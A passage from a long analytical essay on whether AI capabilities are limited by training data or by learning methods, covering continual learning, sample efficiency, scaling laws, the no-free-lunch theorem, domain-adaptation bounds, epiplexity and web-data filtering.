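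LeCun himself also gives a well-known counterexample to the claim that a learner must act. Astronomers can't move planets, yet they learned to predict planetary motion very accurately from observation alone. This worked because planets follow simple rules and nobody adjusts their motion in response to what they are doing, as people adjust heaters. Recordings also contain other people's actions. A video of someone switching on a heater, with a thermometer in view, contains the experiment that the snapshots lacked, and scientific papers describe millions of experiments. A learner that only watches can't choose which experiments it sees, but this may matter less when the collection is large enough.

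A system can act without having a physical body. AlphaProof acted on a proof checker, and LeCun accepts that the reality a system learns from could be a simulation. Even Tan and Jaiswal, who think general intelligence requires embodiment, include virtual environments in their definition. By this standard, models that learn by running code and using the failures as feedback are already learning from experience, and Silver and Sutton count such agents as the start of the change they predict.

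How far this can spread beyond software is much less certain. Silver and Sutton say the world is full of signals that could serve as rewards, such as exam results, energy use or a person's resting heart rate. But AlphaProof could make 100 million attempts because a computer checks a proof quickly. If each attempt were a fitness plan that took three months to show an effect, a million people trying one plan after another would need 25 years to make that many. An agent in such a field would have to learn from far fewer attempts than AlphaProof did, so the learning method matters as much as the source of the data.

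### A world too large for any sample

Silver and Sutton also think that an agent should keep learning after training ends. They want it to have one stream of experience lasting years, and they expect an improving agent to outgrow any fixed procedure for generating data. Khurram Javed and Sutton named the assumption behind this the big world hypothesis. They argue that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't perceive the whole state of the world or represent the best action for every situation, and must rely on approximations.

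*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which Sutton co-wrote, describes an agent that sends out actions and receives observations and a reward. Its designers don't expect the observations to reveal the environment's full state. Lecture slides from McGill University (2022) likewise describe an agent that is smaller than its environment and learns everything from a single stream of experience.

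A simplified case shows why this would favour continual learning. Suppose the world contains a million equally common kinds of situation and an agent can store the right response to only 1,000. If it trains once on a representative sample and then stops learning, it will know what to do 0.1% of the time. But if its work in any one month involves only 500 kinds, an agent that keeps learning can store the responses to those 500 and replace them when the work changes.

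On this view, aiming for a representative training set is a mistake. The earlier definition required $P(x) = W(x)$ for every kind of situation $x$, which treats $W$ as fixed. In a big world, $W$ changes with time and depends on what the agent does, since a delivery robot that takes the stairs will meet different problems from one that waits for the lift. A more accurate notation is $W_t^{\pi}(x)$, the frequency of $x$ at time $t$ for an agent that follows policy $\pi$. Because training changes $\pi$ and the world itself keeps changing, nobody can collect the right sample in advance. Even with a perfect sample, a small agent would use most of its capacity on situations it never meets.

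The simplified case is weak because it assumes that nothing the agent learns about one situation helps with another. In Branwen's example of addition, one procedure can replace an enormous table of answers. Go has about $10^{170}$ positions, far more than any network could store, yet AlphaGo Zero played at a superhuman level with fixed weights because similar positions often call for similar moves. The size of the world therefore does not by itself make lifelong learning necessary. Lifelong learning is necessary because the world changes and because some details, such as which of a firm's customers always pay late, follow no general rule.

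A model with fixed weights can still pick up such details from its input, and Silver and Sutton count this adaptation within a model's context as learning from experience. How much a model can learn this way depends partly on how much its context can hold. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 3,000 tokens at LeCun's ratio of tokens to words. A context of a million tokens would then hold the language from about three weeks of a person's waking life. An agent can keep notes on anything older, but written notes, like other descriptions, lose some of what happened. Notes are good enough for recording which customers pay late. They would probably be less good for a skill that takes months of practice, because reading old notes on playing the violin doesn't enable someone to play it.

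The other reply is that developers can retrain a model regularly. If 2% of the facts a model relies on change each month, a model that nobody updates for a year will be wrong about 21% of them. Retraining every three months keeps that figure below 6%. On this view, no single sample is enough permanently, but developers can still train on large collections of data, as long as they repeat the training. Retraining works best for changes that show up in public data, such as new laws or new versions of software. What one copy of a model learns in one office reaches the next version only if the developer collects it, and many customers would refuse to share it.

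## The view that the learning method is at fault, not the data

A person hired by the same office would learn within a few months which customers pay late, without anyone collecting data or retraining anything. For some researchers, this difference between people and models matters more than any gap in the training data. They reject premise 5 of the argument, that models trained with present methods would learn what they need from the right training set. They think a broader set would add skills, but that the model would still need far more examples than a person to learn the next one.

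### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill

In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defined intelligence in a way that fits this view, as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. By this definition, skill at Go is not enough to show intelligence, because a programmer can write good strategy into the system, or a developer can supply so many games that the system has little left to work out. ARC Prize, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded to test AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, argues that unlimited prior knowledge or training data lets developers "buy" skill and hides how well the system generalises.

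Chollet's full formula has many terms, but for a single task it comes to roughly this:

$$\text{intelligence} \propto \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the system must work out beyond what is in the training examples. The final score is an average over a stated range of tasks.

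Suppose two Go programs start with the same priors and reach the same strength, one after 10,000 games and the other after 10 million. The first is more intelligent by this definition. A third program, trained on the best reply to every possible position, would play perfectly but score zero for intelligence, because its training already included every answer.

Likewise, the more completely a training set covers the situations a system will meet, the less the system's success is evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense.

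In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a scholarly dialogue, one speaker doubts that the broad everyday idea of intelligence reduces to Chollet's definition, efficiency in acquiring skill, but grants that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. The dialogue also raises the question of which kind of efficiency Chollet means. This matters because a system can learn from few examples and still waste computing time.

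*AI Learning Efficiency*, a page on Wellesley College's computer science site, argues that a system that is bad at learning probably lacks what people would want to call general intelligence, because learning is an important part of it. The case against relying on data needs only this weaker claim. ARC Prize counts a system as generally intelligent if it learns as efficiently as people do. It considers the automation of most valuable work a useful goal but a poor measure of intelligence.

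### Sutskever's two students

In the interview with Patel, Sutskever said models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate variations on them.

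The comparison illustrates the claim but is weak evidence for it. Anyone who does very well after 100 hours must be unusually able, and would probably have a good career after 10,000 hours too, so the comparison doesn't show that heavy practice makes a learner narrow. Sutskever argues that the second student has some quality that practice didn't supply and that models lack. He sees the same quality in ordinary teenagers. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make.

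One possible fault in the method is how reinforcement learning uses its scores. A model may take thousands of steps on a problem before it gets a score for the result, and training then applies that one score to every step. A pass or a fail carries little information. If the model passes with probability $p$, the result is worth

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. That is one bit when $p$ is a half and only 0.08 bits when $p$ is 1%. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calculates that training on the longest chains of reasoning may yield less than one bit per 10,000 tokens that the model generates.

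People often learn from a task before they finish it. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong. A value function is a learned estimate of how well a task is going, and Sutskever expects it to make reinforcement learning much more efficient. He doesn't think it explains the whole gap, however, because a system could learn the same things without one, only more slowly. He said he has ideas about what is missing but wouldn't discuss them. He also conceded that human neurons may do more computation than people think, which would make the gap harder to close.

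### Wider data or faster learning

Patel's June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, applies this view to the recent history of AI. He argues that models have improved mainly because developers broadened and improved the training data. He sees no clear sign that models now learn more from the same amount of data.

Patel counts reinforcement learning as a way of producing data. The developer uses computing power to generate many attempts, picks out the good ones with an automatic check, and trains the model to produce more like them. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts, a batch of 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of containing a success. Developers therefore pay experts to demonstrate the work first. Patel found job advertisements for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic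 securities filings. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. A student may do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times.

Patel's other evidence is that openly released models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, a figure he takes from Epoch AI. A company that is behind can train on a leading model's outputs, but it can't see the leader's training tricks. Patel reasons that if those tricks were driving progress, catching up should be harder. The inference is shaky because a leading model's outputs are good partly due to the tricks, so a rival that trains on the outputs gets some of the benefit without knowing the tricks.

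Forethought reaches a more cautious version of the same conclusion. It finds it plausible that better data explain much of the measured gains in training efficiency, and unclear how much models' sample efficiency has improved.

### Counting the words

Patel supports his case by comparing the amount of data that people and models learn from. Eighteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 105,000 hours. At 2,000 words an hour, a person has encountered about 210 million words by adulthood, which he gives as 200 million tokens. He puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference "close to a million fold".

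| Size of the training set | Multiple of a person's 200 million tokens |
|---|---|
| 10 trillion, the bottom of Patel's range | 50,000 |
| 22 trillion, as for four K2-Horizon models | 110,000 |
| 30 trillion, LeCun's 2026 figure | 150,000 |
| 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

A millionfold difference would therefore require a training set of 200 trillion tokens, nine times the size of K2-Horizon's. Patel also counts each word as one token. At 1.5 tokens per word, every multiple in the table falls by a third. Judging by the published training sets, the ratio is closer to 100,000.

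That is still enormous, but the two learners don't end up with the same abilities. The model also learned dozens of languages from its text, and more law and medicine than any one person knows. Chollet's definition calls for comparing learners at equal skill, such as by measuring how much text a model needs to learn one language about as well as a child does.

*AI Learning Efficiency* argues that the approach behind large language models can't learn a language from only millions of tokens. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay on the differences between brains and networks, is more favourable to networks. It cites several like-for-like comparisons, including BabyLM, a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, and an experiment that compared a Transformer's vision with that of chicks raised in virtual reality. It concludes that in such narrow comparisons,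 networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as people and animals do, though it acknowledges that this makes the huge training sets of frontier models harder to explain.

Patel's driving example has a similar difficulty. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but already has 16 years of experience with moving objects. Patel counts those years and still thinks that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Sixteen years is about 93,000 waking hours, so the companies would have needed 93 million to 930 million hours of driving. He gives no figure for how much they used.

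### What a larger network would save

Larger networks learn more from each example, so size alone might explain the difference between people and models. Patel estimates that the human brain has 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) and that a frontier model has roughly 5 trillion weights. If one synapse is equivalent to one weight, the brain is 20 times larger.

He checks this against the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to the results of several hundred training runs in 2022:

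$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain however large $N$ and $D$ became. The second term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. Since the terms are added, a bigger network can reduce the second but not the third.

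The computing power needed for training is proportional to $N \times D$. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore make the network 1% larger by using 1% less data. This lowers the size term by $a$ per cent and raises the data term by $b$ per cent. At the best split the two changes cancel, so

$$a\frac{A}{N^a} = b\frac{B}{D^b}$$

and the size term equals $b/a$ times the data term. Now make the network infinitely large, which removes the size term, and reduce the data to $D'$ tokens until the loss is back where it was:

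$$\frac{B}{D'^b} = \frac{B}{D^b}\left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

With the original constants, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$, the infinite network needs about 8.5 times less data, close to Patel's factor of 10. A network only 20 times larger, Patel's figure for the brain, would need 4.5 times less. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the constants in 2024 and got about 0.348 and 0.366, which lowers the factor for the infinite network to 7.1.

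If a training run on 22 trillion tokens used the best balance of network size and data, an infinitely large network could reach the same loss with 2.6 trillion tokens. That is still 13,000 times what a person takes in. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

The calculation understates the saving for many real models. Developers often train a smaller network on more data than the best split between size and data, because a small network is cheaper to run. If a model has had ten times the best amount of data for its size, the infinite network needs about 29 times less data with either set of constants, which still leaves most of the gap.

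A more serious limitation is that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to networks of at most about 16 billion weights, all trained in much the same way, so it can't be used to predict how a huge network would learn under a different method. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training a network of several trillion weights on a small, varied and heavily filtered dataset, and changing the weights much more than usual at each step. The essay predicts that such a network would do badly for most of its training, memorise little, and then settle on a solution that generalises as people do. It calls the idea "unlikely". Testing it would require only a fairly short training run, followed by hard problems in arithmetic and image recognition.

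### Evolution as earlier training

One reply is that people may need little data because evolution did much of the learning for them. If so, a model's pretraining should be compared to hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, and a child is more like a pretrained model learning its next task.

Patel answers that the human genome is too small to hold a pretrained brain. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, which counts one byte for each of its roughly 3 billion letters. But there are only four letters, so each needs just two bits, and the genome is 0.75 gigabytes. A model with 5 trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, is 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times as large. Even if the whole genome described the brain, it would have one bit for every 17,000 synapses, so evolution can't have set the connections one by one.

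But a short instruction can have large effects. For example, a few lines of code can make a system seek out events that surprise it, which could change everything it learns afterwards. Patel accepts that evolution may have found good learning settings and loss functions. Sutskever likewise thinks evolution may have supplied a small amount of the most useful information. If so, the reply partly supports those who blame the method. Goals and settings for learning are part of the learning method, and a developer who worked them out could copy them without gathering more data.

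But people also bring knowledge to a new task. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* cites an experiment in which Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game, so that players could not recognise a ladder or a spike by sight. People took under two minutes to finish the original game, but more than 20 with the main visual cues hidden. Much of their speed in the original came from what they already knew about objects, whether inherited or learned in childhood.

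Sutskever tries to separate what people inherit from what they learn by comparing old skills with recent ones. Animals have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution may have prepared people for both. He remembers that at the age of five, after a childhood spent mostly at home, he could already recognise cars well enough for driving. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, yet people still learn them quickly and reliably. He infers that people have a better learning method in general. One weakness in this inference is that people designed mathematical notation and programming languages for other people to use, which may be partly why people find them easy.

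Another objection to this view is that nobody has found a better learning method. Neuroscientists have proposed many rules by which a brain might adjust its connections. According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, none of them works better than backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights. The essay adds that the human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain, with no sign of a special design.

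Patel's second answer to the appeal to evolution doesn't depend on the genome. He argues that if pretraining only brings a model to the level of a newborn, or even an educated adult, the model should then need little teaching to learn the next skill. An educated person can learn a new programming language without 100 professors, but he says a pretrained model needs roughly that many. This is a fairer comparison than the one between total word counts, but it applies only to skills that training builds into the weights. A model that reads the manual of an unfamiliar language in its input can often start using the language at once, though it retains nothing once the input is gone.

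### When inefficient learning is good enough

Patel thinks models can be useful without learning the way people do. Most of what an accountant or analyst does is common, so developers can add it to the training data. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub before writing one would not be worth training, because they would be old by the time they finished and could then work on only one project at a time. A model can do all that reading and then work in billions of sessions. If the data for a skill cost $100 million and customers use the skill a billion times, the data costs ten cents per use.

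One reader commented on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that focusing on sample efficiency is a mistake, comparing it to spending a career correcting weaknesses instead of building on strengths.

How far this applies depends on how much of a job repeats. Patel thinks some jobs, including software engineering, regularly present problems far from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote. For such jobs, he says, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find a more efficient learning method.

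### Whether a better learner would still lack data

Forethought thinks that AI systems improving AI software faster and faster inside a data centre would probably produce a method that learns from as few examples as a person needs, or fewer. Human brains show that such a method is possible. Forethought is unsure that training from scratch will become this efficient. It is more hopeful about in-context learning, especially if a model could build up a list of its own internal "thoughts" while it works, instead of a list of words.

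With such a learner, collecting data for a job would be quick. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each occupation recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months, which would produce more than 300 years of recorded work per occupation. Today's methods might need millions of recorded examples for every job, which could take decades to gather.

Forethought admits that the systems searching for the better method would themselves be poor learners. They understand the Transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. A technique they had just invented would have no such material, so they might use it less well than the one it replaced. They could write their own tutorials and examples, though this would take resources. Forethought expects the problem to slow progress but not stop it.

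Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that a better learner would still have too little to learn from. Most skills take practice, and for most tasks the data to practice on don't exist. People have written a great deal about running a company or negotiating with an armed group, but they left few records of the steps they took. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the exception, since the text of a program is the work itself. For other tasks, he writes, even a learner many times more efficient gains nothing if there is no relevant data.

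Forethought's recordings would partly address this, because they would contain the steps that Reed finds missing. Zero is also too low a figure for many tasks. Someone raising money for a company for the first time has negotiated and persuaded people before, and a good learner uses that related experience. Practice still helps, as the usual difference between a senior lawyer and a trainee suggests.

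Reed's argument is stronger for information that nobody has yet. No recording shows which of several new drone designs would help Ukraine most, or what customers will pay for a product that nobody has sold. A simulation can't supply the answer either, since its builders would have to know preferences that buyers reveal only when they buy. A system has to try things in the real world and wait for the results.

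The two also disagree about whether researchers in a data centre could recognise a better learning method if they found one. Reed expects them to improve scores on their own tests and mistake this for progress. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. His example is SWE-bench, a test of repairing software. He reports that the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept.

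Forethought proposes to develop methods on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, and then measure how quickly they learn very different ones. Its examples include the online game *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software and government office computer systems, and it would add a few real-world tasks. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, without any such test, and turned out to work for string theory. That is a striking case, but only one, and AlphaZero and the Transformer are well known partly because they did transfer. Developers could run a small version of the test now by checking whether the methods that learn mathematics from the fewest examples also learn unfamiliar software from the fewest.

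Even if the method transferred, companies might not hand over their data. Firms that sell AI to businesses now promise never to train on their customers' data, because that data is often what gives a company its advantage. Forethought suggests that an AI company could pay more than the data is worth to its owner, or train a private version for that owner alone. The private version would learn more slowly, because it couldn't draw on other firms' data. Some companies may also be barely able to describe their own workflows, according to a comment on willdepue's Substack newsletter by a reader who talks to companies about adopting Claude. A screen recording would avoid that problem, but it would show what an employee did without showing why.

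Forethought guesses that AI would learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the rapid improvement in software. Some work takes longer than a year to produce results. A drug company may wait ten years to find out whether it chose the right drugs to develop, so a system learning that job would need a way to judge its choices long before the results came in.

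## What a representative sample of the world could be

Forethought's plan to record 1,000 people in every occupation would collect as much data on actuaries as on farmers, although hundreds of millions of people farm and only tens of thousands are actuaries. The recordings would represent occupations evenly but not workers. Any attempt to represent the world involves a similar choice, because a sample is always drawn from a list, which statisticians call a sampling frame, and no ready-made list of the world exists. Premise 4 of the argument, that people could assemble a training set that represents the range of situations in the world, takes a sampling frame for granted.

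### Four samples of the same world

To estimate how much Go belongs in a representative sample of a million episodes, suppose that 20 million people each play for an hour a week, a board and its two players take up four square metres, and 2,000 people play for a living.

| What the collector draws at random | Expected episodes of Go in a million |
|---|---|
| A spot on the Earth's surface at a random moment | 0.0005 |
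| An hour of a random person's life | 15 |
| An hour of paid work | 0.6 |
| An entry from a list of 10,000 human activities | 100 |

Each of these samples is representative of its own frame, yet the amount of Go they contain differs by a factor of about 200,000. Their other contents differ just as much. About 71% of the first sample is sea, and about a third of the second is people asleep.

If every activity on a list gets an equal share of the sample, the size of each share depends on how the list groups activities. Suppose Go gets 100 episodes when it has its own entry. If it instead shares one entry with 99 other board games, it gets one episode on average.

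What to sample depends on what the system is for. Random places would suit a system that monitors the oceans, and random hours of people's lives would suit a household robot. A system meant for both needs some of each, in proportions that depend on a judgement about how much each purpose matters. Sampling the requests that people will send to the system doesn't avoid this judgement, because those requests depend on what the system can already do. For example, few people will ask for help with Go from a system that plays it badly.

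Researchers run into the same problem with text. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing training text with a baseline called "Natural", which draws on each source in proportion to its size. The researchers began with the Pile, a widely used collection of text. In the version without copyrighted books and subtitles, 41% of the text came from a single source of web pages. They found this too uneven for comparing methods and moved to Common Pile, which has 30 sources. They first evened out the sizes of those sources, so the "Natural" proportions were partly their own choice.

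Test scores can't show which frame is right, because a set of tests is also a sample of tasks that somebody picked. Finzi and colleagues observe that no set of tests is extensive enough to cover the range of tasks a general-purpose language model will be given.

### No free lunch

A more extreme attempt at neutrality would give equal weight to every possible problem. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that learning would then be impossible. In David Wolpert's 1996 version, each problem is a way of assigning "yes" or "no" to a set of cases. Averaged over all possible assignments, every learner gets exactly half of the unseen cases right.

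To see why, suppose there are four cases, each with a yes-or-no answer, and a learner has seen the answers to three of them. Of the 16 possible assignments of answers, two fit what it has seen, one with "yes" for the fourth case and one with "no". If both are equally likely, no way of guessing beats a coin toss. The same reasoning works for a million cases.

The result depends on the assumption that all assignments are equally likely, which makes past examples no guide to new ones. A later version, in a 2014 textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, drops this assumption and reaches the weaker conclusion that for every learner there is some problem on which it will probably do badly and another learner would do perfectly.

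Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the problems people face are nothing like a random draw from all possible problems. They measure order by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. A million digits of pi have low complexity because a short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. At most a fraction $2^{1-k}$ of all $n$-bit strings can be output by a program at least $k$ bits shorter than the string, so fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits.

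Real datasets shrink by far more than that. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the correct labels of image collections and of several tables of data, and most needed much less space than random labels would. Networks also seem to be biased towards simple patterns, even outside the field they were designed for. The team took tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, turned each row into an image, and gave the images to networks built for computer vision. These networks were biased towards the correct labels over random ones, although the tables have no spatial layout. Untrained language models also gave higher probability to simple number sequences.

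This preference helps because a simple rule that fits many examples is unlikely to have done so by luck. Suppose a rule takes $K$ bits to write down and has been checked on $n$ random examples. With 95% probability,

$$\text{true error} \leq \text{error on the examples} + \sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

With a million examples, the last term is about 6 percentage points for a rule of 10,000 bits. For a rule of a million bits it is 59 points, which makes the guarantee useless.

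Goldblum and colleagues answer the theorem well, since it doesn't apply once some problems are more likely than others. Their evidence that one learner suits everything in the world is weaker. People tend to collect data where they think they can predict something, so the datasets in the experiments were probably selected for having a pattern. The guarantee also covers only new cases from the same distribution as the examples.

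### From one distribution to another

For cases from a different distribution, the standard result is a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns rules that sort cases into two classes. The source, $S$, is the distribution that the learner trains on, and the target, $T$, is the one where people will use it. If $H$ is the set of rules that the learner can represent, then every rule $h$ in $H$ satisfies

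$$\varepsilon_T(h) \leq \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

apart from a further term for the finite number of examples. Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the rule's error rates on the source and the target.

Arjovsky gives the example of a self-driving car trained on data from some cities that then has to drive in others. Suppose part of its software predicts whether a pedestrian is about to cross, and its source error, the share of pedestrians it gets wrong in the training cities, is 2%.

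The second term, half of $d(S,T)$, measures the distance between the two distributions. For each pair of rules in $H$, we can compare how often they disagree in the training cities with how often they disagree in the new city. The term is the largest gap between these two rates across all pairs. If the pair with the largest gap disagrees about 2% of pedestrians in the training cities and 12% in the new one, the term is 10 percentage points. When the gap is large, training may give little reason to choose between two rules that behave very differently in the new city.

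The last term, $\lambda$, is the best joint error, meaning the lowest total of source error and target error that any single rule in $H$ can reach. A raised hand at the kerb might mean "I am about to cross" in the training cities and "taxi" in the new one. A rule that uses only the hand must then be wrong in either the training cities or the new one. If $\lambda$ is 3%, the software's error in the new city is at most $2 + 10 + 3 = 15\%$.

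The bound is a worst case, so the true error may be much lower. It can also be too loose to be useful. If the distance term were 60 points, the limit would be 65%, which is worse than guessing. This is a serious problem for large neural networks, which can represent so many rules that some pair will probably disagree far more often in one place than in the other. Calculating $\lambda$ also requires correct answers from the target, which the developer usually lacks.

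Some developers try to reduce the distance by training a network to represent the source and the target in the same way. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues constructed a simple counterexample in which a network does this and has a small source error, but can still fail on the target. It can fail because the relation between the features and the right answers has changed, as with the raised hand, and representing the two cities in the same way doesn't correct for that change.

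In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved that a learner with no correct answers from the target can't be sure of success unless the two distributions are close and a single rule does well on both. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that even under strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the domain gets larger. In some settings most of these can be unlabelled examples from the target, which are often much easier to get. The result is still discouraging for anyone who wants to sample the whole world, though it too describes the worst case.

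### Rare situations

The bound limits the average error over the target distribution. It seems to support using a representative sample, because the distance is zero when the training distribution matches the target exactly. But rare situations barely affect the average error.

Suppose the world contains 10,000 kinds of rare situation, each occurring once in a million episodes, so that together they make up 1% of all episodes. By the same calculation as for the one-in-ten-million situation earlier, a random sample of a million episodes has a chance of about $1/e$, or 36.8%, of missing any particular kind. It will therefore miss about 3,680 kinds and contain only one example of each of about 3,680 others. The collector would need more than nine million episodes before the expected number of missing kinds fell below one.

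A collector who deliberately gathers ten examples of every kind of situation needs 100,000 episodes, a tenth of the budget. The other 900,000 can follow the world's proportions. The training set then covers every kind, but situations that make up 1% of the world make up 10% of the data.

By the adaptation bound, this is a step backwards. The slides *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) give a version of the bound in which the distance is the total variation, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-W(x)|$, where $P$ is the training distribution and $W$ is the world's. The deliberate collection raises this distance from zero to 0.09, so the guarantee weakens by nine percentage points. Getting every rare situation wrong would add only one percentage point to a system's average error. Few people would accept that if the rare situations included a child running into the road. They would want the bound to give such cases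 more weight than their frequency alone would, which again means choosing a purpose.

The deliberate collector needs to know which rare situations exist. A random sample can help, because it provides an estimate of how much has been missed. I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, showed in 1953 that the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the sample size, estimates the chance that the next episode will be of a new kind. In this example, the missing kinds together make up an estimated $3{,}680/10^6$, or 0.37%, of episodes. A collector could take a random sample first and use this estimate to decide how much more to search.

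How many kinds of data the training sample must cover also depends on what the learner can carry over from one kind to another. Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems*, studied a simplified Transformer that infers from examples in its input how to turn one list of numbers into another, where each number in the second list is a weighted sum of those in the first. They prove that the trained model can be relied on to generalise to a set of new tasks if and only if every setting of its weights that is best for the training tasks is also best for the new ones. They call training tasks that meet this condition diverse relative to the new tasks.

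Suppose every training task multiplies a list of numbers by a single factor. Many settings of the weights solve all such tasks, including some that fail on tasks that mix the numbers in the list. Training on a billion more factors wouldn't rule those settings out, but training on a few tasks that mix the numbers could. So the training set doesn't need to contain each kind of task in the same proportion as the new tasks, but whether it is diverse enough depends on what the new tasks are.

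### Choosing data for tasks nobody has named

Finzi and colleagues proposed a way to value data without naming a target. Epiplexity, which they introduced in January 2026, measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. Imagine sending someone a dataset in two parts. The first is a program that predicts the data, and the second is the information needed to correct its predictions. A longer program may predict better and so need fewer corrections. Among all programs that run within a time limit $T$, let $P^*$ be the one that makes the total as short as possible:

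$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\left(|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right)$$

The length of this program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity of the data $X$. The expected length of the corrections is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data's information looks random to a learner with that much time. A file that repeats one line has low epiplexity because a tiny program can predict it. A file of random passwords also has low epiplexity because no program can do better than guessing. The source code of a complicated algorithm has higher epiplexity because predicting it requires representing how its parts depend on one another.

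Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. In the simpler of their two methods, they take the loss on each token when it first appears in training, subtract the trained network's loss on the same token, and add up the differences. Suppose the loss on a million tokens of text falls in a straight line from 8 bits to 2. The estimate is roughly $\frac{1}{2} \times 6 \times 10^6$, or 3 million bits. For random characters, the loss stays at 8 bits and the estimate is zero. If the text repeats one line and the loss drops to zero within 100 tokens, the estimate is at most 800 bits. The other method is slower and more rigorous. It usually gives an estimate several times smaller but tends to rank datasets in the same order.

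In one of their experiments, they trained models on a large collection of chess games in two formats. The first listed the moves and then the final position. The second gave the final position first, so the model had to work out how the players could have reached it. The second format had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, models that had started with the second format were as good at chess puzzles as the others and better at judging which side was ahead. Both training sets contained the same games in the same proportions, so something other than representativeness must explain the difference.

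Finzi and colleagues argue that training on data with high epiplexity leaves more structure in a model, which the model may be able to reuse on tasks nobody anticipated. They add that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task, because epiplexity measures how much structure there is and not whether it is relevant. For example, a model might learn a lot of structure from chess games that doesn't help it with cooking.

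A dataset's epiplexity also depends on the learner. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies the measure to models that generate their own training data and concludes that useful data must be neither too simple nor too hard for the current model. So the best training set for a small model may not be the best for a larger one.

There is still little evidence that epiplexity predicts performance on new tasks. Su and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original paper, trained a small model on each of the five largest sources in the Pile. The epiplexity of each source had a correlation of 0.88 with the model's average score on seven tests, but with only five sources, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to nearly one. When they used an estimate of epiplexity to choose training data, average scores rose by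 about one percentage point over the "Natural" baseline. The largest model in these experiments had 1.3 billion weights. All the tests were familiar language benchmarks, so the results provide little evidence about very different tasks, such as controlling a robot.

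## Whether selected data beat representative data

Developers were selecting training text long before anyone proposed epiplexity, and their cruder methods have sometimes brought larger gains. Their experiments also test how much proportions matter. Nobody has a representative sample of the world to train on, but a random sample of a web crawl keeps the crawl's own proportions. If those proportions were worth keeping, a model trained on the random sample should beat one trained on selected pages.

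### From a web crawl to a training set

Many open collections of web text start from Common Crawl, a public archive that has saved snapshots of the web since 2007. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they cut 96 snapshots down to two training sets:

1. They extracted the text from each page, blocked adult sites, and dropped pages that were very repetitive or not in English. This left about 36 trillion tokens.
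2. They removed duplicates, which left 20 trillion.
3. They applied rules about layout, such as dropping pages where few lines end in punctuation. The remaining 15 trillion tokens are the FineWeb dataset.
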